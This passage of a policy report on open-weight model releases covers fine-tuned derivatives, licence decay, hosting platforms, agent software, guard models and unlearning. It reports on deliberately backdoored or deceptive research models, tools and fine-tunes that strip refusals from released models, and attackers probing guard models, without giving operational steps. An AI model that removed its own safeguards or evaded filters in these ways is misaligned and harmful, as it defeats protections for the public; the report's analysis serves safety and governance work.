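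Zhang proposes six attributes for describing attackers. A specialist fine-tune mainly reduces how much an attacker needs of two of them, knowledge of the field and time. A developer could measure this reduction by having competent engineers with no background in the field build a specialist from the public assistant, using public data and a fixed budget, and comparing it with the developer's own unpublished specialist. A small difference would mean that the release adds little. If the difference is large in a dangerous field, the developer should keep the weights private and offer the specialist as a service to customers whose identity it has checked.

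An adapter needs the same scrutiny as a complete fine-tune, because anyone with the public model can use it to get the whole specialist.

### Versions with deliberate flaws

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to have a fault, such as a tendency to deceive or bad behaviour triggered by a hidden phrase, to test whether their methods can find or repair it. Other researchers need the same model to check the results.

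*SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing safety training that fine-tuning has weakened. Its developers are releasing adapters with weakened safety training in stages, along with models whose safety training is intact for comparison. Their licence allows research and auditing but forbids commercial exploitation and any use that degrades the safety of deployed models. They say this restriction is what limits the risk of misuse.

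A person who wants a harmful model is unlikely to obey a licence. The release is still defensible because thousands of models with weaker safeguards are already public. The greater danger is that somebody may copy a flawed model under a new name, leave out the warning, and pass it to a business that builds a product on it. Ordinary tests reveal weak refusals but may miss a hidden trigger. Researchers should therefore state the flaw in the model's name and publish the trigger. They should also judge a flawed model with a dangerous special skill as a specialist model, whatever its purpose.

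| Version | Who gains most | Safety training | What it adds once the assistant is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Researchers; companies building their own assistant | None | Little for misuse; a cleaner start for other developers |
| Post-trained assistant | Nearly everyone | Present, but users can remove it | – |
| Specialist | Professionals in the field | Often weaker | Whatever scarce data or skill went into it |
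| Deliberately flawed version | Safety researchers | Faulty by design | Little, unless people mistake it for a sound model |

### How many versions other people make

A derivative is any model made from another, whether by fine-tuning, adding an adapter, merging it with a different model or compressing it. In October 2025, a group led from Peking University counted 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face and 1,033,781 links between a model and a derivative of it (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*).

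Many derivatives are trivial copies or models that nobody uses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) therefore counts a derivative only if people have downloaded it more than five times, and leaves out files merely repackaged for home computers. By this count, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Alibaba's choices about safety training thus affect far more derivatives than any other developer's.

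10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of them; the rest were merged models and training datasets. The company found candidates mainly by keyword and used an AI model to sort them, so it will have missed versions that are not labelled as uncensored.

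Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the site carried a tag for missing safeguards in July. Digital Today reported that, according to the creator of one free tool for removing safeguards, people had made over 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. All the counts suggest rapid growth. 10a Labs found that makers published about 89 new altered models a month before that tool appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

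Even so, these models make up well under 1% of the repositories on Hugging Face. That share is a poor measure of harm, since one effective model can do more damage than a thousand neglected ones. What people build with the models is a better indication. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. It judged 25% of them explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. The largest group of applications overall was general chatbots.

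### One skilled team and many users

The four tiers of actor in Tse and colleagues' framework differ in what each can do to a model:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on tricks and tools that others have published.
- **Skilled developers** can train an adapter or edit a model on a single machine.
- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model and engineer agent software around it.
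- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the original developer.

Data from 10a Labs show how a skilled group's altered models reach ordinary users. At least 1,055 accounts had made altered models, and most had published just one. A largely separate set of about 1,000 accounts compressed these models to run on home computers. Compression turned one maker's 192 originals into roughly 1,800 copies, apparently without coordination.

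Removing refusals no longer takes a professional team, however. Michigan Public reports in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that it used to require time and deep expertise but became dramatically easier in early 2026. The removal tool's creator says it stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 about 90 minutes after the model's release. Google replied that this was a known technical challenge for open models in general. A developer should therefore assume that people in every tier will have a version without refusals almost immediately. The professional and well-resourced tiers matter more for adding abilities the model lacks.

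The largest models may be a partial exception. Tse and colleagues think their misuse will mostly involve well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power. The counts offer some support for this, since 41% of the altered models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. But a model's size does little to stop people from publishing an altered version. Stokel-Walker found one account advertising an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro on 11 November, a week after Moonshot released the weights. Most people could not run it at home, but they could rent machines to run it.

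### Losing safety training by accident

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign, widely used datasets can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A likely reason is that such data contains few examples of refusing, so the training gradually overwrites that behaviour. A hospital that fine-tunes an assistant to summarise its notes could end up with one that summarises well but is more likely to explain how to misuse the drugs it mentions. The hospital would not notice this change if it tested only the summaries.

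Developers can make the same mistake, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. They should repeat their safety tests on every fine-tune they plan to publish, because the original assistant's results are poor evidence of how safe a specialized model made from it will be.

More recent research has sought ways to measure and repair the damage, though the results are still narrow. The tests in *SafeTune* covered one pass through the training data, using adapters at fixed settings. A smaller study with different datasets and adapter sizes suggested that some of the patterns hold more widely. *SafeTune* leaves open whether a repaired model stays repaired after further fine-tuning, and whether its advice would work on someone else's model that comes without training records.

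The library is meant for whoever did the fine-tuning. That person is best placed to measure and repair the loss, because they have both the original and the fine-tuned model and know what changed, while the original developer will probably never see the derivative. The developer can still help by publishing the tests it used to check refusals, so that the hospital can run them again. Otherwise, the hospital would have to invent its own tests for dangers outside its field.

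### How use restrictions fade

Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as forbidding surveillance or weapons work, and expect them to apply to derivatives. Fine-tuning doesn't carry these conditions over automatically, as it does the model's abilities, so each person who uploads a derivative has to state them again.

Xu and colleagues measured how often people do. They reconstructed family trees of models on Hugging Face from the site's labels, model descriptions and patterns in model names. They then used a program to look for restrictions on use in each model's licence. Checked against human judgement, the program was right about 96% of the restrictions it reported and found 91% of those that existed. They identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants over up to ten steps.

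The proportion of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would display a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The pattern was similar for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

Xu and colleagues also found that public information was enough to tell which conditions applied for only 38% of models one step from the original. The figure was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because, from there on, at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to judge which conditions apply.

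The loss at the first step probably matters more than the horizon. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more derivations from the original. Few people use a model seven steps away, but many use one that is a single step away, where the conditions are already unclear more often than not.

Part of the problem may be specific to AI models. Xu and colleagues followed a strict type of software licence through chains of Python packages. On a scale where 1 is the strictest, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. These chains stay visible because software packages list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found a steeper loss when people build applications from models. Licences designed for AI, with bans on uses such as surveillance, survived only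 4.2% of those steps. The two measurements are not quite alike, since Xu and colleagues tracked how strict a licence was, while *Don't Trust the Label* tracked whether a restriction was present.

When conditions fade from view, the model does not become more capable, and the conditions may still be legally binding. The loss mainly affects honest users, who would have followed the conditions if they had seen them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues against having such conditions at all, because people who intend harm may ignore them while everyone else bears the legal and administrative burden. Many developers already do without them, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences. A developer should not rely on written conditions to make an otherwise dangerous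 fine-tune safe to publish.

### What hosting platforms can do

After a release, the sites that host models are among the few places where anyone can still act on derivatives. Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had labelled it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and that other accounts were advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others up.

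The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. The removal tool's developer told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", which has an obvious use for security testers. However, the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward argues that although determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, giving everybody a model with the safeguards already removed is different.

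Deleting the original fine-tuned models one at a time does little, but copying is concentrated in fewer accounts. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of all the compressed copies, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Platforms could achieve more by dealing with a few large redistributors than by pursuing a thousand small makers. The effect might not last, because compression is easy to automate and other accounts could take over.

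Making altered models less convenient to use may work better than trying to prevent them from existing. New applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new altered models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. One family of altered models powered 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama offered it by default. If a platform stopped recommending such models or removed them from its default list, casual use would fall, though a determined attacker could still get them.

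*Don't Trust the Label* suggests that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of a model's ancestors and warn users when those licences conflict with the model's own. Platforms can also record each user's consent to a use policy before a download, as Hugging Face does for *Apertus 1.5* (2026). This covers only the official copy, since anyone can upload another copy without the condition.

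Xu and colleagues simulated stricter rules. Under one, the platform copied restrictions from a model's ancestors whenever the model's own were missing. The horizon stayed at seven steps if the platform applied this rule to fewer than half of the unlabelled models. Many family trees contain no stated conditions, so there is nothing to copy. Another rule required every model to have definite terms and treated a model as restricted if its ancestors had no stated terms. This rule moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps when applied to half of the unlabelled models, and to 19.8 steps when applied to three quarters.

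The second rule achieves this partly by definition, because it supplies an answer where there was none. A harmless translation model would become restricted by default if its maker forgot to choose a licence. That may be a reasonable trade-off for getting people to fill in the form, but it would not recover what the original developers wanted.

A platform might eventually check adapters without relying on what their makers say. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a program to infer what an adapter does from its weights alone, without running it. The program predicted how adapters for a small Llama model would score on a set of science questions, with an average error of about a third of a percentage point. It was much worse at identifying which emotions an adapter's training data had covered. Han and colleagues propose the method for indexing and searching large collections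 of adapters. Detecting harmful adapters this way would be harder, because their makers would have a reason to disguise them.

### The benefits of other people's versions

Platforms and developers also have reasons to encourage derivatives, which account for much of the value of releasing weights. Hardly anyone can afford to train a capable model from scratch, so for most people the only realistic way to have their own is to alter someone else's. *Open AI in the Wild* studied an online community of people who run models on their own computers. One member said that retraining was impractical with limited computing power, but that Meta's published models still honoured the spirit of open source.

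Public weights help most where the original developer has little reason to do the fine-tuning itself. Tse and colleagues mention languages with little written material, regional needs and specialised professional tasks. A developer may never build a legal assistant for a language with 200,000 speakers, but a local university can if the weights are public.

Counts of derivatives exaggerate this benefit as much as they exaggerate the harm, because a million links include many compressed copies and abandoned experiments. The number of clinics, schools and small firms that depend on a derivative would be a better measure, but it can't be worked out from downloads. Lambert and Brand point out that one large organisation may download a model once and use it indefinitely, while automated tests download small models repeatedly.

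A developer can still encourage useful derivatives. Since people tend to build on whatever is easiest to run, the developer should publish its own compressed versions after checking that the safety training still works in them. Otherwise many honest users will get compressed copies from third parties, who may have removed the safeguards or never checked that they survived compression.

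## Should applications, agent software and safety filters be part of the release?

Every downloadable version of a model is a file of numbers, and people need software to use it. That software affects how much the model can achieve, who can use it, and whether anything screens its answers. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to decide separately whether to release the agent software, the safety filters and the finished application.

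### The same weights with different agent software

Agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, determines what the model sees at each step, which tools it can use, what happens when a tool fails, and when the work stops. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on repairing security flaws. The researchers began with a simple agent with one model, a command line and some instructions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, read records of the agent's attempts on practice flaws and proposed changes to its instructions, tools and memory. The researchers kept a change only if it raised the success rate on a separate set of tasks, and they never altered the weights.

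The main test was SEC-bench, a set of 200 real flaws. A repair counts as successful if the program still builds and the input that triggered the flaw no longer does.

| Model | Repairs with simple agent software | Repairs with tailored agent software |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (small) | 4.8% | 40.8% |

The improvements came from fixing problems in how each model worked, and hardly any of the changes taught the models about security. Gemma-4-31B tended to get stuck, and 45% of its attempts ran out of steps or time before it submitted a repair. In one attempt it printed the same few pieces of code 133 times in a row. The tailored software interrupts the model after three repeated commands and lets it restart with a note to itself, which cut unfinished attempts to 0.5%. The small Gemma model stopped too early, so it got a tool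 that rebuilds the program and tries the attack again, and instructions to continue until that tool reports success. Gpt-oss kept corrupting files when it edited several lines at once, so it got a better editing tool.

Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular coding agents. Switching agents typically changed the outcome on 13% of 45 hard tasks, but so did running the same agent again. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across three agents, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The choice of agent affected token use more than accuracy. For example, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one agent as with another.

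These results are compatible with the first because Liu and Han and Dan and colleagues compared finished, general-purpose products, while Lbath and colleagues compared a basic agent with one tailored to each model's weaknesses. Strong models also had less room to improve, since Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of Dan and colleagues' tasks with every agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that moving from minimal to full-featured agent software raised GLM-5.1's score on coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% and Kimi K2.6's from 52.0% to 60.5%. Switching between two good agent products probably changes performance little on average, but replacing a poor one can improve it a great deal.

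### Testing and publishing agent software

OpenAI ran its worst-case test on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, with only simple agent software. Many of the model's failures in that test came from bad working habits similar to those that tailored software fixed in the repair experiment. This suggests that OpenAI's result was a low estimate of what a skilled user could get from the model. It doesn't show that gpt-oss would have succeeded as an attacker, because Lbath and colleagues applied their method only to repairs.

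Further training can make up for weak agent software, but it may take many more practice attempts. Lbath and colleagues also used the practice flaws to train Gemma-4-31B's weights by reinforcement learning, while keeping the simple agent software. The model needed 1,408 attempts to reach the success rate that tailored software had reached after 190. The same training did not significantly improve the small Gemma model, even after 3,584 attempts. Worst-case testers should therefore try to improve the agent software as well as the weights.

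Evaluators can also learn something by giving the model many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared the small gpt-oss-20b, running with optimised agent software, with the ordinary gpt-oss-120b on LawBench, a set of legal tasks. The small model was 16 points ahead when each had one attempt, but 4 points behind when each had 64. Good agent software seems mostly to make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which matters most to an attacker who gets only one chance.

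Publishing general-purpose agent software adds little risk, because capable programs such as OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are already public. The release of specialised agent software should be decided on separately. Lbath and colleagues published both their tailored repair agents and the program that builds them, and acknowledged that their method is dual-use. Publishing the repair agents is easy to defend, since they are short, readable files that help people fix flaws. The program that builds them is more sensitive, because someone could replace its test for a successful repair with a test for a successful attack.

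Keeping such software secret may not help much for long. Opus 5.5's part in tailoring the agent for Gemma-4-31B took 85 minutes and cost about $22, not counting the cost of running Gemma. An attacker might not need a closed model for this step. Tailoring by Meta's downloadable Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 26.7 points, though it raised gpt-oss's by only 3.8. Software tailored to one model also doesn't always work with others. The agent built for Muse-Glimmer made gpt-oss 12.2 points worse.

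A developer can estimate the risk of releasing its agent software much as it would for a specialist fine-tune, by comparing the software with what competent outsiders can build in a few days. If the developer's version is far better at something dangerous, the developer should keep it private or share it only with vetted security partners, even if it publishes the weights.

### What people need in order to use a model

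In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a component available and making it accessible. A model can be free to download but still impossible for most people to use. They divide the variables that determine access into three groups. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to store, run or fine-tune the model. Technical usability covers interfaces, software libraries, the skill required, response times, and rules about who may use the model. Utility covers what people can do with the model, which depends on its languages, the types and length of input it accepts, how recent its knowledge is, and how well the developer documented it.

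Better access helps harmful users as well as honest ones. A simple interface lets a doctor use a model without programming, but Solaiman and colleagues note that simple interfaces to image models have also led to sexual deepfakes made by and of minors. Adding support for another language lets more people use a model, including fraudsters, sometimes in regions with few people to monitor abuse.

Resourcing is the easiest of the three to calculate. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights times the size of each, plus about 20% for running it. A weight stored in 8 bits takes one byte, so Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights take 816 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025.

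| Model | Weights | Memory to run it | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 816 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 1,632 GB | about 1,960 GB | 14 H200s, about $448,000 |
| 816 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 816 GB | about 980 GB | 7 H200s, about $224,000 |
| 816 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 408 GB | about 490 GB | 4 H200s, about $128,000 |
| 20 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 10 GB | about 12 GB | One 16 GB graphics card |

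These minimum figures exclude the rest of the server, electricity, and the extra memory needed for long inputs, which came to 123 GB for the largest Llama 3.1 model at its maximum length. Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory but can make the answers worse. Meta presumably did this to get Muse Spark Open to run on two desktop computers. Many people who play video games already own the hardware in the last row. TechInformed reported that one of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter models fits on a 16 GB card.

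A user of a hosted application needs only a browser or a phone, because the operator pays for the chips and spreads the cost over many customers. In early 2025, the eight H200 chips recommended for running DeepSeek V3 cost about $256,000. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so the price of the chips alone would have bought more than 230 billion tokens.

Hosting a model also makes it available to careless and malicious people, but the operator can see what they do and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't count on this protection, because any company with enough chips can host the same weights without filters or logs.

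### Guard models

Some developers publish a guard model that deployers can put in front of whatever model they use. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The deployer writes a policy, such as a ban on selling weapons. The guard model takes the policy and a piece of text as input, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and outputs a label. A games forum and a children's charity can therefore use the same guard model with different rules.

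On OpenAI's hardest internal test, the larger version of its guard model was right 46.3% of the time (*Technical Report*, 2025). That score understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because the model had to apply several policies to each text and OpenAI counted the result as correct only if every label was right. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2% on the same test, and ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5%.

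OpenAI reported F1 scores on two public datasets. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The larger version scored 82.9% on one dataset and 79.3% on the other, and the smaller version did at least as well on both. These scores are good enough to reduce harmful content but not to block all of it. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that the guard models are too slow and costly to check everything on a large platform. For a similar internal model, OpenAI uses smaller, faster filters to select the texts that need a closer look. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the guard models when a deployer lacks enough examples to train a filter, or when a well-explained decision matters more than a fast one.

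Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes with a fixed set of categories. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it covers 119 languages and dialects and labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. The third label is for content that some deployers would allow and others would not. *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests the safety of Arabic language models, describes two variants of Qwen3Guard, each in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One variant classifies a whole prompt or answer, identifies the type of harm, and records whether the model refused. The other checks an answer token by token as the model generates it, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through.

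Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the guard model. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that safeguards around a model suppress a capability only under certain conditions and do not remove it. Developers should therefore assess how dangerous the weights are as if there were no guard model.

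Guard models are still worth publishing, because most deployers want their products to be safe and many could not build a good filter themselves. A guard model also keeps working when fine-tuning weakens the main model's refusals, as could happen when a hospital trains a model on its own notes. A deployer can also replace a guard model or rewrite its policy without changing the main model.

Publishing a guard model lets attackers practise on it until they find wording that gets past it. A developer can limit this problem by using a different filter in its own products. OpenAI has not released its internal model, which scored 52.2% on the test with several policies. The guard models themselves add little risk. OpenAI fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without extra biology or cybersecurity data, and concluded that its earlier worst-case findings applied to them too.

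### What each company in the chain can control

The company that trains a closed model often also hosts it and runs the application. With open weights, several organisations split these jobs. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on an April 2024 workshop held with GitHub, describes four main roles.

| Role | What it can control | What it cannot control |
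|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which trains and publishes the model | Training data, safety tests, documentation, timing and terms of release | What people do with downloaded copies |
| Model adapter, which fine-tunes it | Whether safeguards survive, and tests of the new version | Further changes by other people |
| Hosting service, which stores or runs models | Which models it lists, who may download them, and all use of models it runs itself | Copies that people run elsewhere |
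| Application developer, which builds the product | Filters, tools, permissions, logs and user accounts | Other products built on the same weights |

Partnership on AI uses sexual images made without consent as an example of a harm that several parties can help prevent. The model provider can screen its training data, the model adapter can add filters, the hosting service can remove models tailored to produce such images, and the application developer can detect the images and let users report them. But when a person downloads the original weights and runs them at home, no adapter or application developer is involved, so only the provider and the hosting service had a chance to prevent the harm.

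A hosting service has much more control over models it runs for users than over those it only stores. When it runs a model, it can monitor requests much as an application developer does. Partnership on AI notes that a service that only offers downloads enforces its rules through user accounts, which works better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

### Does responsibility follow control?

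In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that people should answer for harm according to the choices they controlled. A model may write a command to delete a database, but the agent's builder decides whether that command can run. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where car makers, drivers and bars each have rules for their own decisions.

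The principle works well for ordinary accidents. Suppose a shop connects an open-weight model to its customer records, lets it delete entries without approval, and keeps no backup. If the model deletes the records, the shop is mainly to blame, because it could have prevented the loss with a simple permission setting. Blaming the model's developer would give other shops less reason to set up their systems carefully.

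Control is a less reliable guide to responsibility when whoever has it lacks information. The hospital whose fine-tuned model lost some refusals controlled the fine-tuning, but it may not have known this could happen. The original developer probably knew, and had tests that would have revealed the problem. A developer that fails to pass on such warnings and tests should therefore be partly responsible. Partnership on AI warns that responsibility can otherwise be left unassigned when several organisations are involved.

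Deliberate misuse is the hardest case. A criminal who removes the refusals, writes the agent software and runs the model on private hardware controls every step after the download. The criminal is responsible for the harm, but the developer had the last chance to prevent it, before publication. Buytaert accepts that this is the strongest argument for restricting a release. He would let a government block a release that would make catastrophic harm much easier, if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would.

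Taken literally, the principle would also reward developers for giving up control. A company that publishes weights can no longer monitor or block anyone, so it would seem to owe the public less than a company that runs the same model as a service. The principle is defensible only if publishing counts as a choice the developer must answer for. Buytaert's example of bars supports this reading. A bar does not control how its customers drive, but many American states can hold it liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then causes harm. By the same logic, a developer should share responsibility for serious misuse that its tests gave it good reason to expect, but not for every bad use of its model.

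### Weights without an application, or an application without weights

A developer that publishes weights without an application has no direct contact with most of its users. It earns nothing directly from their use and learns little about what goes wrong. Other companies choose the settings most people use, and some choose badly, as when Ollama offered a family of altered models by default. People without technical skill or suitable hardware also have to wait for someone else to build a product.

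A developer that offers an application without weights keeps its income, its logs and its ability to fix or withdraw the model. Its users cannot run the model privately, examine its internals, fine-tune it freely, or keep a version that works for them. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company cannot use such an application to process them.

Many developers offer both an application and downloadable weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This suits honest users, who can choose between convenience and control. But the application's safeguards protect the public only from people who use the application, and anyone planning serious harm can download the weights. A developer should therefore publish the weights only if doing so would be acceptable without an application. In that case, adding general-purpose agent software and a guard model can make the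 release more useful. Otherwise, a hosted application can still give the teacher or small business most of what they wanted, though it won't meet the needs of the hospital or the researcher.

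## Can the parts be separated?

Separability is the degree to which a developer can release one component or capability of a model without also giving away another. Developers rely on it when they publish a model's weights but keep a security fine-tune private, or when they leave dangerous biology texts out of the training data in the hope that the model will be safe to release.

Whether the parts of a model can be separated depends on whether they are files, information or capabilities. A developer can always publish one file and keep another private. Information can be separated if outsiders cannot reconstruct the withheld component from the published one. A capability can be separated if the developer can leave it out of the weights and still have a good model. Researchers have had some success leaving scientific subjects out of small models, but software security may be too closely tied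 to ordinary programming to leave out.

### Withholding a file

OpenAI published gpt-oss but not the versions it had trained for its worst-case test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published models trained without certain biology texts, along with the filter code, but not the removed texts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied how well a safeguard in protein models survives further training. They withheld the models as well as the sorted data and the fine-tuning code.

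Withholding a file offers less protection if others can easily reproduce it. The protein data came from public sources, so outsiders could reproduce what Maiwald and colleagues withheld by sorting the data and training the models themselves. They could not rebuild a collection of private patient records this way, though they might recover parts of it from a model trained on it.

### What one component gives away about another

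Published weights can contain some of the training text that the developer withheld. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of particular books open models could reproduce. The researchers extracted large amounts of some books, including works by Joyce, Rowling and Tolkien. Meta's Llama models from version 3 onwards had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimate. The researchers reconstructed one heavily memorised book by giving a model a single passage from it and letting it continue. They stress that most of their measurements do not show that a whole book can be recovered, and that heavy memorisation doesn't guarantee it.

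Famous books appear on the web in many copies and quotations, which probably explains why models memorise them so well. A private letter that appears once among trillions of tokens is much less likely to be reproduced in full. Models may be more likely to reproduce fine-tuning data, because the set is small and developers often train on it several times. A developer that withholds data for privacy or copyright reasons should therefore check whether the finished model can continue the withheld documents from their opening lines.

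Developers can copy a model's abilities from its outputs even when its weights stay private. The projects that matched DeepSeek's small reasoning model did so by training on examples that R1 had written. Safeguards on the original model may not prevent this copying. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that even a safeguarded model's outputs may be used to train harmful abilities into another model.

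A model trained on another model's outputs mainly learns what those outputs cover. O'Brien and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used this limit for safety. Researchers trained models of up to 500 million parameters on another model's outputs, leaving out the unwanted subject, and the ability stayed suppressed in tests of up to 500 steps of further training. The operator of a hosted model can also look for customers who collect outputs in bulk, which the publisher of open weights cannot do.

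Publishing an assistant's weights lets others reproduce most fine-tunes that need no scarce data. Wallace and colleagues needed only modest adjustments to bring gpt-oss's refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities, so OpenAI protected little by withholding the version that rarely refused. Withholding the biology version probably protected more, because the team had trained it partly on OpenAI's internal datasets and thought that assembling some of the material took more expertise than a novice would have.

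| Component released | What it partly discloses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training text | Strong for some well-known books, weak for obscure text |
| Weights or hosted access | The model's abilities, through its outputs | Strong for mathematical reasoning, limited for dangerous skills |
| Weights of the assistant | A version without refusals | Very strong; people have published thousands |
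| Weights of the assistant | A specialist fine-tune | Mixed; depends on whether others can get the specialist data |
| Training data and recipe | The weights | Strong for small models; few outsiders could afford to try it with large ones |
| Training data before and after filtering | The texts that the filter removed | Certain, since anyone can compare the two |

### Removing an ability after training

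Suppose a developer finds, shortly before release, that its model has a dangerous ability in one subject. Ideally it would delete that ability and publish the rest. It can try to do this with unlearning methods, which train or edit a finished model to remove chosen knowledge or skills. For open weights, the result also needs tamper resistance, meaning that restoring the ability must take a lot of effort.

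Siddiqui and colleagues note that unlearning often only suppresses an ability, so someone can later bring it back. In a review of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often in far fewer.

The newest results, from *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), are no better. Proud and Fram tested a range of methods at Reflection, which publishes open-weight models itself, and none met all three of their requirements: removing a chosen ability, withstanding attempts to restore it, and leaving neighbouring skills intact. They used public models of up to 8 billion parameters and avoided hazardous material by targeting harmless substitutes, such as capital cities, facts about film directors and the programming language Perl.

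A model can refuse every direct question about a subject and still retain knowledge of it. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to answer wrongly if someone removed the refusals. Both refused all 159 test questions. But when a weaker model proposed possible answers and the researchers asked about each one, the altered models chose the right answer 91% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96% for the original. An attacker would have gained nothing in this test, because across all 159 questions, including those where the list lacked the right answer, the altered models did slightly worse than the weaker model alone.

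The model's ability to write Perl was difficult to remove in a controlled way. When Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers at once, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the target. Editing a single layer lowered the score gradually, and all five such runs reached the target without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance.

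They also found that rounding can distort the results. Developers usually publish a model with less precise numbers than they used to train it, which can erase small changes. In some early runs, the apparent loss of Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. A developer should therefore test the exact file it plans to publish.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone is not enough to show that an open-weight model is safe. Reflection would have had a commercial use for a method that worked, so its negative result is more convincing.

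### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering avoids the difficulty of removing knowledge from a model, because it keeps the subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for biology terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further review. A small AI classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then examine the rest and decide which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Casper and colleagues note that this version discards many harmless documents.

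The researchers measured the effect with exam questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

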